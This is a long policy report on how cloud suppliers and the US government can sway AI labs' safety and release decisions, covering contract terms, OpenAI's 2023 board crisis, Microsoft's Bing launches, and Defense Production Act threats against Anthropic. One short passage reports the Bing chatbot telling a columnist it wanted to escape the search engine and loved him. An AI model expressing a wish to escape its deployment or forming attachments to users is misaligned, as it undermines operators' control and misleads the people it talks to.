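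Microsoft and OpenAI also set up a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft said in 2023 that the board reviewed models above agreed capability thresholds before their first release, and that it had reviewed GPT-4. If the board's approval was binding, each company could have held back the other's launch. It is not publicly known how the board voted or what happened if the two sides disagreed. The October 2025 announcement did not mention the board, so it is unclear whether Microsoft still has this role.

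### When a supplier can suspend or end service

Most of what is known about Anthropic's cloud contracts comes from the company's summary in its prospectus. Rijo lists the 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed with the prospectus in October. They include a chip lease and five financing agreements, but no cloud services contract with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The cloud contracts' clauses on suspension and on obeying the law are therefore not public.

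The cloud companies' standard customer terms show what powers a supplier usually keeps. Amazon's agreement has long allowed it to suspend a customer whose use creates a security risk or could expose Amazon to liability. Amazon can also end the agreement immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities". Google's terms allow suspension when the law requires it. These terms are only a rough guide, because a lab that has promised a supplier more than $100 billion will have negotiated its own, probably with tighter limits on the supplier's powers.

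If a contract allowed suspension only when the law required it, a cloud company that cut off a lab at an official's informal request would risk being sued. If the contract also covered requests, the company could cut off the lab without breaching it, and the official would need only to persuade the company rather than find a legal power that applied.

Suspension can be much faster than termination. In January 2021 Amazon suspended Parler, a social network, with about a day's notice after concluding that it was failing to remove posts that encouraged violence. Parler argued that its contract entitled it to 30 days' notice, but a federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service, because the agreement also allowed immediate suspension. Suspending Anthropic would cost Amazon far more, because Parler was a small customer in which Amazon had no stake.

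A cloud company's usage policy can affect a safety decision too, but only by adding restrictions. For example, a ban on using the service for hacking might push a lab to add safeguards to a model that writes attack code. The policy can't make a lab permit something the lab forbids, so a defence ministry that wanted a lab to allow the use of its model for choosing targets would need the cloud company to use some other power.

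Anthropic has few ways to end its largest contracts. Zinner reports that it can end its agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the problem. It can also cancel parts of the Microsoft agreement if Microsoft never delivered the capacity. If Anthropic moved its work elsewhere because it disliked how a supplier was treating it, it would probably have to pay both the old supplier and the new one. Less is known about when the suppliers can end the contracts.

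A government order would make this even harder, because contracts often excuse a supplier that stops work when the law requires it. Anthropic might then have no breach to rely on, and so no right to end the agreement. The minimum payments to Google and Amazon are subject to adjustments and exceptions, but it's unclear from the public description whether these cover a government order.

SpaceX's compute agreements with Anthropic are easier to leave. Neither side can cancel the first before January 2027 or the second before March. After that, either company can end them on 90 days' written notice, apparently without showing a breach. If SpaceX gave notice on both, Anthropic could have to replace all of this capacity within three months. SpaceX would lose the rent, but it also owns a competing lab and is a large government contractor, so it could have reasons to give notice that are unrelated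 to price.

A supplier can also put pressure on a lab without ending or suspending anything. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the cloud companies may put their own computing needs, or those of "competitors in which they have invested", ahead of Anthropic's. Anthropic also says that its sales arrangements let these companies see its prices and commercial terms on the platforms they run. They could therefore learn which customers were buying a restricted model and on what terms, though not necessarily what Anthropic's safety tests had found.

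### Investment paid in stages

Some of the money that partners have promised Anthropic depends on conditions. None of the published conditions mentions safety, but Google can defer any payment that depends on Anthropic meeting its revenue targets. A cautious decision that reduced revenue could therefore also delay funding.

For example, suppose Anthropic held back a model for six months because testers had found that it could help design a pathogen. Anthropic's sales would grow more slowly, and the company might miss a target. Google could then defer a payment without expressing any view about the model's delay. If an official had been urging Google to press Anthropic for an earlier release, Google would have an ordinary commercial reason under the clause to defer the payment.

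This pressure is weak at present. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the revenue targets. Google's purchase of shares at the listing also covered half of the $20 billion it had yet to provide, and removed the conditions on that half. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the listing and the private sale. With that money, Anthropic could go without Google's remaining $10 billion for a long time.

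Amazon's further investment depends on capacity milestones. Delaying the release of a finished model would not directly affect them, but if Anthropic slowed the training of larger models and so took on new capacity more slowly, it might wait longer for Amazon's money. AMD has a similar arrangement tied to the delivery and deployment of its chips.

Lenders also have penalties. Rijo found that Broadcom's rent notes carry 13 per cent interest instead of 9 if they are issued during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period". On the full $42 billion, the difference would be about $1.7 billion a year. Amazon can recover its remaining loans at maturity by withholding money it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements, but only up to the amount Anthropic owes it.

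Zinner points out that the existence of such rights doesn't show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. They are also common in business, where investors often want to see results before paying the next instalment.

### Public, redacted and reported terms

Anthropic's listing made many of these terms public. In June, Nolan still described the conversion terms of Amazon's loans as undisclosed, and the trust agreement was still private in early October. OpenAI has made no comparable filing, so much less of its contract with Microsoft is public.

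| Terms | What is public |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's charter, trust agreement and founders' agreement | The documents themselves |
| Anthropic's financing from Google, Amazon and Broadcom | The agreements, with parts blacked out |
| Anthropic's cloud and SpaceX compute contracts | Anthropic's summary of minimum spending and cancellation rights |
| Microsoft's contract with OpenAI | The companies' announcements, and press reports |
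| The Deployment Safety Board | Descriptions by the companies, and press reports |

US rules let a company black out terms it treats as confidential and considers immaterial to investors. Rijo reports that Anthropic withheld the revenue targets tied to Google's funding, the capacity amounts tied to Amazon's, and several of the prices at which loans convert into shares. Outsiders can see that Google may defer a payment, but not how long Anthropic could delay a model before that happened.

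### A right to decide and the power to raise the cost

If a partner has a right to decide, the lab needs its consent. A lab that released a model without the approval its contract required would be in breach, and the partner could ask a court to stop the release. The Deployment Safety Board may have given Microsoft such a right. The published terms don't give Amazon, Google or SpaceX one over Anthropic.

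These companies can only make a decision more expensive, so the lab still chooses whether to go ahead with it. If Google deferred $10 billion because Anthropic had delayed a model, Anthropic could accept the deferral and continue the delay. The partner may lose money too. SpaceX can't withdraw its data centres from Anthropic without giving up the rent, whereas a company with a veto could block a release at little cost to itself.

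If a partner had a veto, government officials would need to win over only that company. Without a veto, they need a partner that can hurt the lab enough to sway it and is willing to take some of the harm itself. But this kind of pressure is easier to hide. A veto leaves a record of who refused and when, while a cloud company that gives its next block of chips to another customer can say that demand was high.

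At the extreme, a cloud company's power to refuse to run a model has much the same effect as voting control of the lab. Anthropic's founders and trust could keep every vote and still be unable to offer a model to the public if the companies that own the data centres declined to run it.

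## Have cloud partners changed a lab's release or safety decisions on their own account?

Microsoft helped reverse the dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023. It may also have tested an OpenAI model on the public in India before a joint safety board had approved the model. No government took part in either case, so both show how a cloud partner behaves when acting for itself.

Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competing lab. He accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission and Microsoft of helping it do so. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 court documents from the case and notes that they are a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims. In January 2026 the judge found enough evidence for a jury to consider whether Microsoft knew of wrongdoing, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance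 to Avoid Trial With Musk*. The jury never settled that point; it found in May that Musk had sued too late, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

When no government is involved, the test for leverage is whether OpenAI changed its decision, whether Microsoft's pressure contributed to the change, and whether OpenAI would have made the same change anyway.

### Five days in November 2023

At noon on Friday 17 November, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman by four votes to none. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They relied partly on a report in which Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing AGI safely, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). In public, the board said only that Altman had not been "consistently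 candid" with it.

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of Altman's firing only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer and the board's choice for interim chief executive, called to tell him. Nadella later testified that a director should have contacted him first, Courthouse News reported. By Friday night, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had resigned, as had its head of research and a handful of others. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would leave too.

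On Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman that he had an idea, and by evening Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., ready to register when the state office opened on Monday. Microsoft estimated that hiring the OpenAI team would cost about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and replace the OpenAI equity they would lose.

On Sunday the board refused to bring Altman back and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team.

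On Monday, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board resigned. They included Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. By Tuesday Altman was negotiating his return and texting Microsoft's executives to ask who should sit on a new board. Late that night OpenAI announced that he was coming back. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a technology executive, Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only one of the four previous directors to stay.

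### Microsoft's influence and the staff's

McCauley testified that OpenAI had been "structured to resist pressure from investors", Piedmont Exedra reported from the trial. The structure worked in one sense, because Microsoft had no vote and could not stop the dismissal. But the board's power over the company would mean little if the staff left, and Microsoft made it much easier for them to leave.

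Employees who resign in protest usually have to find new jobs separately and give up any shares they haven't yet earned. Microsoft offered to keep the team together and was prepared to make up the lost equity. It could also offer them something close to their old work because, besides its data centres and its licence to OpenAI's technology, it had the right to place 20 of its own employees inside the lab. A few Microsoft teams already had access to the code and weights of an OpenAI model, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Lokmat Times. (The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run it.)

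None of the messages GeekWire describes contains a threat to cut off OpenAI's compute. In 2017, when Microsoft declined because of the cost to supply the servers OpenAI wanted for training a system to play the video game Dota 2, OpenAI took the project to Google. By 2023 its contract tied it to Microsoft's cloud, so if its staff had left to work for Microsoft, the board would also have had to run the company on Microsoft's servers.

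Microsoft had its own reasons to fear a collapse. GeekWire reported from the trial that, according to Nadella's testimony, the company had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" because it could not afford to build separate supercomputers for OpenAI and itself. He said in his deposition that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that losing them to a competitor would have been the worst outcome. The offer was believable because Microsoft would rather have spent $25 billion than lose them.

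The board reversed its decision partly because of Microsoft's offer. The best alternative explanation is that the staff would have forced the reversal without it. Senior people resigned on Friday, two days before Nadella's public offer. Employees also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Other investors reportedly wanted Altman back too. Sutskever testified that he changed his mind because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. Murati backed Altman's return for a similar reason, even though she thought he had been dishonest with her, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*.

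Staff loyalty probably explains more of the result than Microsoft does. If the employees had accepted the dismissal, an offer of jobs at Microsoft would not have moved the board. But if they had had nowhere to go as a group, fewer might have signed, and the board might have had weeks to persuade them. Nadella's worry about competitors suggests that other employers would have hired them, though perhaps not all at once.

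### Who joined the new board

Microsoft's influence is easier to trace in the choice of directors. Altman asked Nadella and his colleagues about candidates, and they replied within minutes. Scott gave a "strong strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, according to GeekWire, which obtained the messages with the names restored. Scott had suggested Bing Gordon, a venture capitalist, until Nadella pointed out Gordon's connections to Amazon. Nadella testified that he opposed both candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Neither joined the board. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation whom Nadella had suggested, became a director the following year.

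Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called Summers "too risky", but Summers joined anyway. After the trial testimony, Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said Nadella had personally vetted and approved the new directors, as California Insider reported. Nadella said in court that he made suggestions after Altman started the conversation, and that the board could have ignored them. Both accounts fit the messages fairly well. Microsoft had no right to reject anyone, but Altman wanted directors his main supplier could accept, and he asked Microsoft before settling on them.

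This was a fight over control, and although the board's complaints about Altman were partly about safety, no model's release or safeguards depended on the outcome that week. Any effect on safety came later, from people leaving. Toner and McCauley left the board, and Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried their replacements lacked "the same kind of safety experience". When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested as directors had a background in safety, he said he didn't think safety was the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to make sure OpenAI "doesn't blow up".

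After the crisis, OpenAI dissolved two teams that worked on long-term AI risks. Campbell, who belonged to one of them, said the company had become more focused on products during her time there. The reported testimony doesn't connect Microsoft to the closures, and OpenAI's leaders had commercial reasons of their own to focus on products.

### The test in India

The most serious safety allegation involves the Deployment Safety Board, through which Microsoft and OpenAI jointly reviewed new models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a June 2024 New York Times article, republished by the NZ Herald, that Microsoft quietly began testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. By his account, the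 board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and it did nothing to stop a wider launch.

A Microsoft spokesman disputed this at the time, saying the Indian tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved it. Microsoft had told Semafor in 2023 that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using earlier models. Those models may explain the odd reports from India, but Microsoft could still have switched to GPT-4 later in the test.

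It is also unclear which body should have reviewed the model. In a policy paper for the UK government, Microsoft (2023) said the joint board's processes dated from 2021 and applied before a model's "first release or downstream deployment". If those processes were in force in 2022, a public test of GPT-4 should have gone through them. But the spokesman mentioned a predecessor to the board, which suggests that the board took its final form later.

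Campbell repeated the allegation at the 2026 trial. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 through Bing in India before the safety board evaluated it. She didn't think the model was very dangerous, but she wanted the company to set strong precedents before its technology became more powerful. Her testimony makes the allegation more credible, although she and Kokotajlo may have heard it from the same colleagues.

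If they are right, this was a safety decision, because it concerned whether the public should use a model before anyone had finished checking it. But Microsoft did not pressure OpenAI into changing its mind. Microsoft already had the model and a search engine to put it in, so it could go ahead without asking.

Besides Microsoft's denial, another rival explanation is that OpenAI didn't take the review seriously either. Murati testified that Altman was untruthful about whether a new model needed the board's review, and Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman released a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, without that review. Kokotajlo himself complained that OpenAI's safety procedures rarely slowed anything down. If OpenAI treated the review as optional, Microsoft may have skipped a step that OpenAI would not have insisted on.

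### The launch of Bing's chatbot

In February 2023 Microsoft opened a Bing chatbot to a limited number of users. It ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI released under its own name five weeks later. OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of building a chatbot on the unreleased model, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*.

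The chatbot soon told a New York Times columnist that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him. Microsoft and OpenAI hurried to reassure the public (Fortune, 2023). Some users in India appeared to have seen similar behaviour months earlier.

Microsoft's policy paper describes a more careful launch. It says the company tested the model extensively with OpenAI, ran several more rounds of tests on the chatbot itself, and held a limited preview to catch problems before a wider release. The safeguards included filters on the chatbot's answers and a cap on exchanges per session, because long conversations tended to drift.

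Here too the decision concerned safety, and Microsoft appears to have made it against OpenAI's advice. But acting against a warning is not the same as forcing OpenAI to give in, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI tried to hold the model back. OpenAI had also shown little caution itself when it released ChatGPT ten weeks earlier without telling its board, whose members learned of it from Twitter. Most likely, both companies wanted to move quickly and Microsoft was willing to accept somewhat more risk.

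The launch also shows what Microsoft's licence meant in practice, since OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4 did not bind its partner.

### Pressure to earn money sooner

Microsoft also encouraged OpenAI to become more commercial. Murati testified that the goal OpenAI cited most often in 2022 was reaching $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott needed to see this figure to justify Microsoft's next investment of up to $10 billion. OpenAI hired more salespeople and built up its business with large companies.

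This is good evidence of pressure, though it reached Murati through Altman, who had his own reasons to want a bigger business. OpenAI needed a lot of money for compute, whoever supplied it. During negotiations in 2021, Altman told Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". It is hard to tell how far Microsoft demanded the target and how far Altman was happy to adopt it.

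In January 2023 Nadella asked Altman when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT subscriptions, and told him "sooner is best". OpenAI launched the paid version on 1 February. Altman had already said he hoped to be ready by the end of January, so Nadella's message seems to have had little effect.

Both decisions were about money. A lab trying to meet a revenue target has less reason to delay a product for further safety tests, but the published testimony contains no example of OpenAI dropping a test or weakening a safeguard to meet this one.

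### Bargaining over the 2025 restructuring

Microsoft did have a veto over what an OpenAI memo from June 2019 called "Major Decisions", which included mergers, payments to partners and changes to the company's structure. These decisions needed investors' approval, with votes weighted by the amount each had invested, and Microsoft had supplied 85 per cent of the money.

The veto became important in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that it would replace its structure, which capped investors' profits, with a more conventional one. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" on OpenAI's board but had to approve the change. A large investment led by SoftBank depended on completing the restructuring by the end of 2025, so Microsoft could have cost OpenAI that money by refusing to sign.

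Microsoft and OpenAI disagreed about how much of the new company Microsoft should own. Microsoft's bank, Morgan Stanley, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while OpenAI's bank, Goldman Sachs, valued it at $353 billion. The two companies also disagreed over OpenAI's $3 billion purchase of a coding company, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Weighs Antitrust Complaint as Microsoft Partnership Talks Falter*.

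In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour. According to Reuters' *OpenAI executives have discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behavior*, the plan could include asking federal regulators to review the contract and running a public campaign. This would have reversed the usual direction of pressure, with a lab using the state against its cloud partner. Even an unsuccessful complaint could have led to years of legal work for Microsoft and official scrutiny of its other businesses.

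OpenAI apparently never filed the complaint. ITPro's *OpenAI considered accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behavior* treated it as a negotiating tactic, and the leak may have been enough to show Microsoft what a long dispute would involve. OpenAI did meet with the office of the EU's antitrust chief on 24 September and described the difficulty of competing with entrenched companies, naming Microsoft, Google and Apple, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns EU Antitrust Watchdogs of Big Tech’s Data Dominance* (2025). But OpenAI and Microsoft had already signed a preliminary agreement on 11 September, so the meeting can't explain why they reached one.

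Microsoft and OpenAI completed the deal on 28 October. Microsoft got its 27 per cent stake and OpenAI's commitment to buy $250 billion of cloud services, but gave up its right of first refusal. Six days later OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon.

Microsoft's veto almost certainly improved its terms, since OpenAI could not restructure without Microsoft's approval. It is less certain how much of the $250 billion resulted from the veto, because OpenAI needed vast amounts of compute anyway and might have bought much of it from Microsoft without being pushed. Nadella defended the size of Microsoft's stake as a reward for risking money on a young lab that might have returned nothing.

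The effect of the threatened complaint is harder to judge. Microsoft gave up some of its hold over OpenAI's cloud business, which is roughly what a regulator might have asked for. But it had been loosening that hold since January 2025, before the threat became public, and it also stood to gain as a shareholder if OpenAI received SoftBank's money.

Most of the bargaining between OpenAI and Microsoft was about money and control. The exception was the AGI clause, which let OpenAI cut off Microsoft's access to its technology. OpenAI gave up that power in the same deal that settled the price of its shares and the size of its cloud bill.

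## What powers can the US government use on a lab's cloud partners?

The US government has strong legal powers to take computing capacity from a cloud company for defence work, but much weaker ones to make the company drop a particular lab. For that, officials would probably have to rely on favours the company wants, or simply ask. The table lists the powers roughly from most to least formal.

| Power | Who can use it | What they must show | What a cloud company might do to a lab | Publicly known use on a lab through its cloud |
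|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence priority and allocation orders | The president, or agencies acting for him | A national defence need | Give the government capacity promised to the lab | None |
| Defence information demands | The same | A defined purpose, and no adequate data elsewhere in government | Report on the data centres the lab uses | Ordered in 2023, since revoked |
| Customer-identification rules | The Commerce Department | A foreign customer | Report a foreign lab's training runs | Proposed in 2024 |
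| Conditions in federal contracts | Agencies that buy cloud services | A purchasing reason | Require the lab to accept federal terms, or stop selling its model to agencies | Proposed in 2026 |
| Permits, tariffs and chip licences | The president and several agencies | Often very little | Delay capacity or investment to keep a favour | None |
| Requests and threats | Any official | Nothing | Anything its contract with the lab allows | None proven |

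### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act is a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) divides its main power into two parts. The president can require a company to fill a government order before anyone else's, and agencies regularly use such priority orders, including for software. He can also make a company accept a contract it doesn't want, and allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions he sets.

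A priority order could harm a lab without naming it. Suppose the Pentagon ordered four months' use of 40,000 AI chips from a hyperscaler with no spare capacity. The hyperscaler might take them from a block it had promised to a lab, which would delay the lab's next training run. The lab would struggle to sue for breach of contract, because the Defense Production Act shields companies from damages when obeying an order makes them break other commitments. This protection is in one of the few sections of the Act that never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

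The Defense Production Act's protection from liability may also cover companies that follow informal government requests. During the Vietnam War, the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas delivered airliners late to Eastern Air Lines after officials pressed it to put military work first. A federal appeals court ruled in 1976 that the Act could excuse such delays even without a formal order.

The president can use these powers when he thinks it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) says he must also find that the material is scarce and critical, and that the government can't meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The statute requires those findings for controls on a material's general distribution among civilians, so an order for one block of chips might not need them.

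An order telling a hyperscaler to stop renting to Anthropic would be much harder to justify, because the government would not be obtaining anything for itself. It would have to rely on the broadly worded allocation power. Presidents used this power to ration metals in the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies in the coronavirus pandemic. Rozenshtein cites research by James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, showing that they have barely used it otherwise. Courts are also sceptical when an agency claims vast authority from unclear wording.

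### The threat to use the Act on Anthropic

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth told Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that he might invoke the Act if the company didn't accept the Pentagon's terms by Friday. Officials also threatened to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). Anthropic would not let the military use its model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* reported that some experts thought using the Act this way would be unprecedented.

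Rozenshtein thinks the law depends on what the Pentagon demanded. If the Pentagon wanted Claude without the restrictions in Anthropic's contract, it could argue that this was the same product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that it doesn't sell unrestricted Claude to anyone, and the regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply. He thinks neither argument is certain to win, though the breadth of the allocation power slightly favours the government.

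The Pentagon would have a weaker case for making Anthropic retrain Claude without its safeguards, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Anthropic could also argue that this would violate its First Amendment right to free speech by forcing it to express values it rejects. Courts have not settled whether training a model counts as expression.

The threat could put pressure on Anthropic even if it was legally weak, because a company that defies an order risks criminal penalties and several competitors had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms. But Anthropic kept its restrictions, and by Friday the administration had apparently dropped the idea in favour of a supply chain designation, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. The two threats were also hard to reconcile, since the designation treated Claude as a danger to defence systems,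 while the order would have treated it as so important to defence that the government had to have it.

The Pentagon made this threat to Anthropic directly, but a future order could go to a cloud partner such as Amazon, which already runs Claude for its own customers. The order could require Amazon to serve the model to the military without Anthropic's contractual restrictions. Amazon could object that it has no right to sell Claude on those terms and therefore doesn't supply that product. If that objection failed, the military could get around Anthropic's usage policy without Anthropic's help. It would still get the model as trained, which might refuse some requests.

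Most of the Act's powers expire on 11 December 2026 under a stopgap law printed in the Congressional Record (2026), unless Congress extends them again. They lapsed in 1990–91 and in the autumn of 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A president who uses the Act aggressively could make Congress less willing to renew it. Senator Elizabeth Warren warned that using it against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

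A House bill would extend the Act to 2031 but allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026. The limit might not restrain a president much, since presidents can declare national emergencies themselves and usually have dozens in force.

### Rules on reporting compute and identifying customers

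The Defense Production Act also lets the president demand information. President Biden used this power in an October 2023 executive order, which required labs to report on how they trained their most powerful models, the results of safety tests and how they protected model weights. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report the location and computing power of those clusters, so the order applied to hyperscalers as well as labs.

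In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed turning these demands into quarterly reports. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before the department adopted the rule. The Act still contains the power to require information, so a later president could make similar demands while the Act is in force.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department made a second proposal, which would require American cloud companies to check the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained highly capable models that could help with cyberattacks. It would also allow certain foreign customers' accounts to be restricted or banned. This was a direct power to deny compute, but it would not apply to an American lab. The Biden administration never finalised the rule, and no final version is known to have followed. Separate controls on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips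 also concern foreign users.

Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that cloud companies should also identify and report American customers training frontier models, which neither of the federal proposals would have required. If Congress or an agency adopted that idea, the government would no longer depend on cloud companies to volunteer this information.

### Conditions in federal contracts

When a large cloud company sells a lab's model to a federal agency, the agency can set conditions that the lab must meet. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing contracts for the whole government, proposed a clause for AI suppliers. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the clause would have given the government a licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and overridden any conflicting commercial terms.

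Under that draft, Amazon could not have sold Claude to an agency if Anthropic barred the agency from using it for surveillance. Amazon would have had to persuade Anthropic to lift the ban for government users or stop offering them Claude. The draft also made the contractor responsible for its AI supplier's compliance, which would have given Amazon a reason to press Anthropic on the government's behalf.

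GSA softened its proposed AI contract clause in June after industry objected. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the revised draft limits the government's licence to the purposes of each contract. The draft also sets separate duties for a model's developer and its host, and the main contractor must pass these on to each. Both drafts require models to follow "unbiased AI principles", such as being truthful and not favouring ideological dogmas. A hyperscaler selling to an agency might therefore have to ask a lab to change how it develops a model, not just how customers may use it.

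The revised draft makes sudden punishment harder. The government would have to describe a breach of these principles in writing and give the contractor a chance to fix it before making the contractor pay for removing the system. GSA took comments until early August.

The Pentagon sets its own contract terms, and in January 2026 Hegseth ordered it to include "any lawful use" language in all its AI contracts within 180 days. A cloud company that sells a lab's models to the Pentagon would need the lab's agreement to offer them on those terms.

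These conditions threaten a lab's government sales, which may be a small part of its business. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, and its only other listed federal contract was worth $18,960, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). By April 2026 the company's revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year. After Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, GSA removed the company from its purchasing lists, then restored it after a judge blocked the directive in March. To seriously hurt the lab, the government would need a hyperscaler to withhold commercial services as well.

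### What the hyperscalers earn from federal work

None of the three hyperscalers publishes its total federal revenue, but their largest known contracts give a rough idea:

- In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, running to 2028.
- The National Security Agency gave Amazon a separate contract worth up to $10 billion.
- In 2020 the CIA chose five companies, including all three hyperscalers, for a programme reportedly worth tens of billions over 15 years.

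The Pentagon's $9 billion contract averages less than $2 billion a year, split among four companies. Anthropic's minimum spending with Amazon averages $11 billion a year, so Amazon would lose more by dropping Anthropic than by losing its share of the Pentagon contract.

Federal contracts matter more to cloud companies than their annual value suggests. In November 2025 Amazon announced plans to invest up to $50 billion in data centres for federal customers, and much of that money would be at risk if the government switched to other providers. Microsoft could also lose sales of Windows and Office to federal agencies. Defence work can reassure banks and foreign governments that a cloud is secure, so a company that publicly broke with the Pentagon could lose other customers too.

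In 2019 the Pentagon awarded a $10 billion cloud contract to Microsoft, and Amazon sued, claiming that President Trump had interfered to punish it because its founder, Jeff Bezos, owned *The Washington Post*. The Pentagon's inspector general found no sign that anyone had pressured the officials who chose Microsoft, but White House limits on testimony kept him from determining whether Trump had tried to influence the award. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021. Even without proof of interference, the dispute gave Amazon's managers reason to think that displeasing a president could cost the company money.

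### Permits, tariffs and chip licences

The hyperscalers may have more to lose from government decisions unrelated to its cloud purchases. In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced AI chips but exempted those bound for American data centres. If a hyperscaler imported $40 billion of such chips in a year and lost the exemption, it would owe $10 billion, more than the whole value of the Pentagon's shared cloud contract.

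A hyperscaler also needs a Commerce Department licence to ship advanced chips to its data centres in some countries. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it had received licences to send Nvidia chips to the United Arab Emirates. Officials need to give little public explanation for refusing or delaying a licence, and Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of what agencies do. (The same department can also restrict the export of AI models themselves.)

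Federal permits give the government leverage because the hyperscalers are in a hurry to build. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up approvals for large data centres. An agency could delay one company's project by months, without refusing a permit, by returning to its normal pace.

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences for those sales. The deal had nothing to do with a lab's safety decisions, but it makes it more plausible that the administration would ask a company for a concession unrelated to the licence itself.

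There is no public record of an official making such a favour depend on how a hyperscaler treated a lab. Such a bargain would suit the persuasion route because nobody would need to state it to a company that is waiting for a licence and already knows which labs the government dislikes.

### When a request becomes a threat

Officials may criticise a lab in public and try to persuade its cloud partner to act, but the First Amendment forbids them from threatening the partner in order to punish or suppress the lab's speech. Three Supreme Court cases set out most of the law on this kind of pressure.

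In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. Its letters thanked him for his cooperation and reminded him that the commission could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited to ask what he had done in response. He stopped selling the books, and four publishers sued. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, even though the commission had no power to punish anyone. The publishers could sue even though the commission had pressured their distributor rather than them. A lab might similarly sue over government threats to its cloud company.

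*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same rule to business services. The National Rifle Association (NRA) accused Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers in New York, of pressing them to stop doing business with the NRA because it promoted gun rights. She had allegedly told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that, if the allegations were true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. Officials may not coerce private companies "in order to punish or suppress views that the government disfavors". To decide whether a message was a threat, courts consider its wording and tone, the official's authority, any mention of consequences and how the company understood it.

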